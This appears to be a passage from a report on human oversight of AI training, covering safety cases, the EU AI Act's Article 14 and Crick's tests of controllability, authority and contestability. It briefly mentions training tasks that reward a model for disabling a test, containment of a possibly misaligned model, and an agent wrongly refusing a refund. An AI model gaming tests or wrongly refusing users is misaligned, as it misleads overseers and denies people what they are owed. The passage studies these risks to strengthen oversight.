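Such decisions are rare compared with training items, so a company can give each one days of expert attention. To use that time well, the approver needs more than the pipeline's own summary. One possible format is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a training run might include the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 practice tasks reward the model for disabling a test. The approver could then see that an audit of 300 tasks is too small to support the claim, even if it found no problems, and could ask for 30,000 reviews, another kind of evidence that is stronger, or a weaker claim.

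Bodkin and colleagues would require human oversight of self-improving AI systems until a strong safety case shows that the oversight is unnecessary. Researchers have outlined how to argue that technical controls are enough to contain a powerful and possibly misaligned model, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, nobody has yet completed such a case. A safety case makes it easier for outsiders to disagree, because the disputed step is in writing. Its writers usually want to go ahead, though, and may leave out a danger nobody has asked about.

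### Control, authority and contestability

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to do. As Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop*, they must be aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop the system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 covers oversight of systems in use, so it doesn't by itself require a person to approve each round of training.

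Requiring an overseer by law doesn't guarantee that the overseer can do the job. Crick cites a 2022 review by Green of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that these policies often rely on people to do things they can't do reliably, according to the evidence, and that this can give false reassurance about a flawed system. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It said a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

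Crick proposes three tests of whether human involvement is real: controllability, authority and contestability. He developed them for automated decisions about people, such as those on benefits or job applications, but they can also apply to a training pipeline.

Controllability depends on whether the person overseeing training has the information, time and technical means to intervene. An engineer with a stop button has little control if the first sign of trouble appears after training has finished, or if nobody kept an earlier version of the model. A developer can test this by planting a fault in a small training run and timing how long someone takes to notice it, stop the run and restore the previous version.

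Reviewers have authority if they have permission to act and can use it in practice. OpenAI's testers could say that the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off, but their doubts didn't delay its release. If a company's reviewers have never delayed a release, they may have found nothing to object to, or their objections may not affect decisions. Records of what happened after each objection would help to distinguish the two.

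Contestability requires that people affected by a decision know AI played a part in it, understand enough to challenge it, and have somewhere to take the challenge. In a pipeline like CARE, such a person could be a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused. The customer knows what was in the bag, which the model and its reviewers may not. If the company lets the customer appeal to someone who can correct the record, the refusal can become a known failure. Otherwise the pipeline may keep the conversation as an example of a case handled well.
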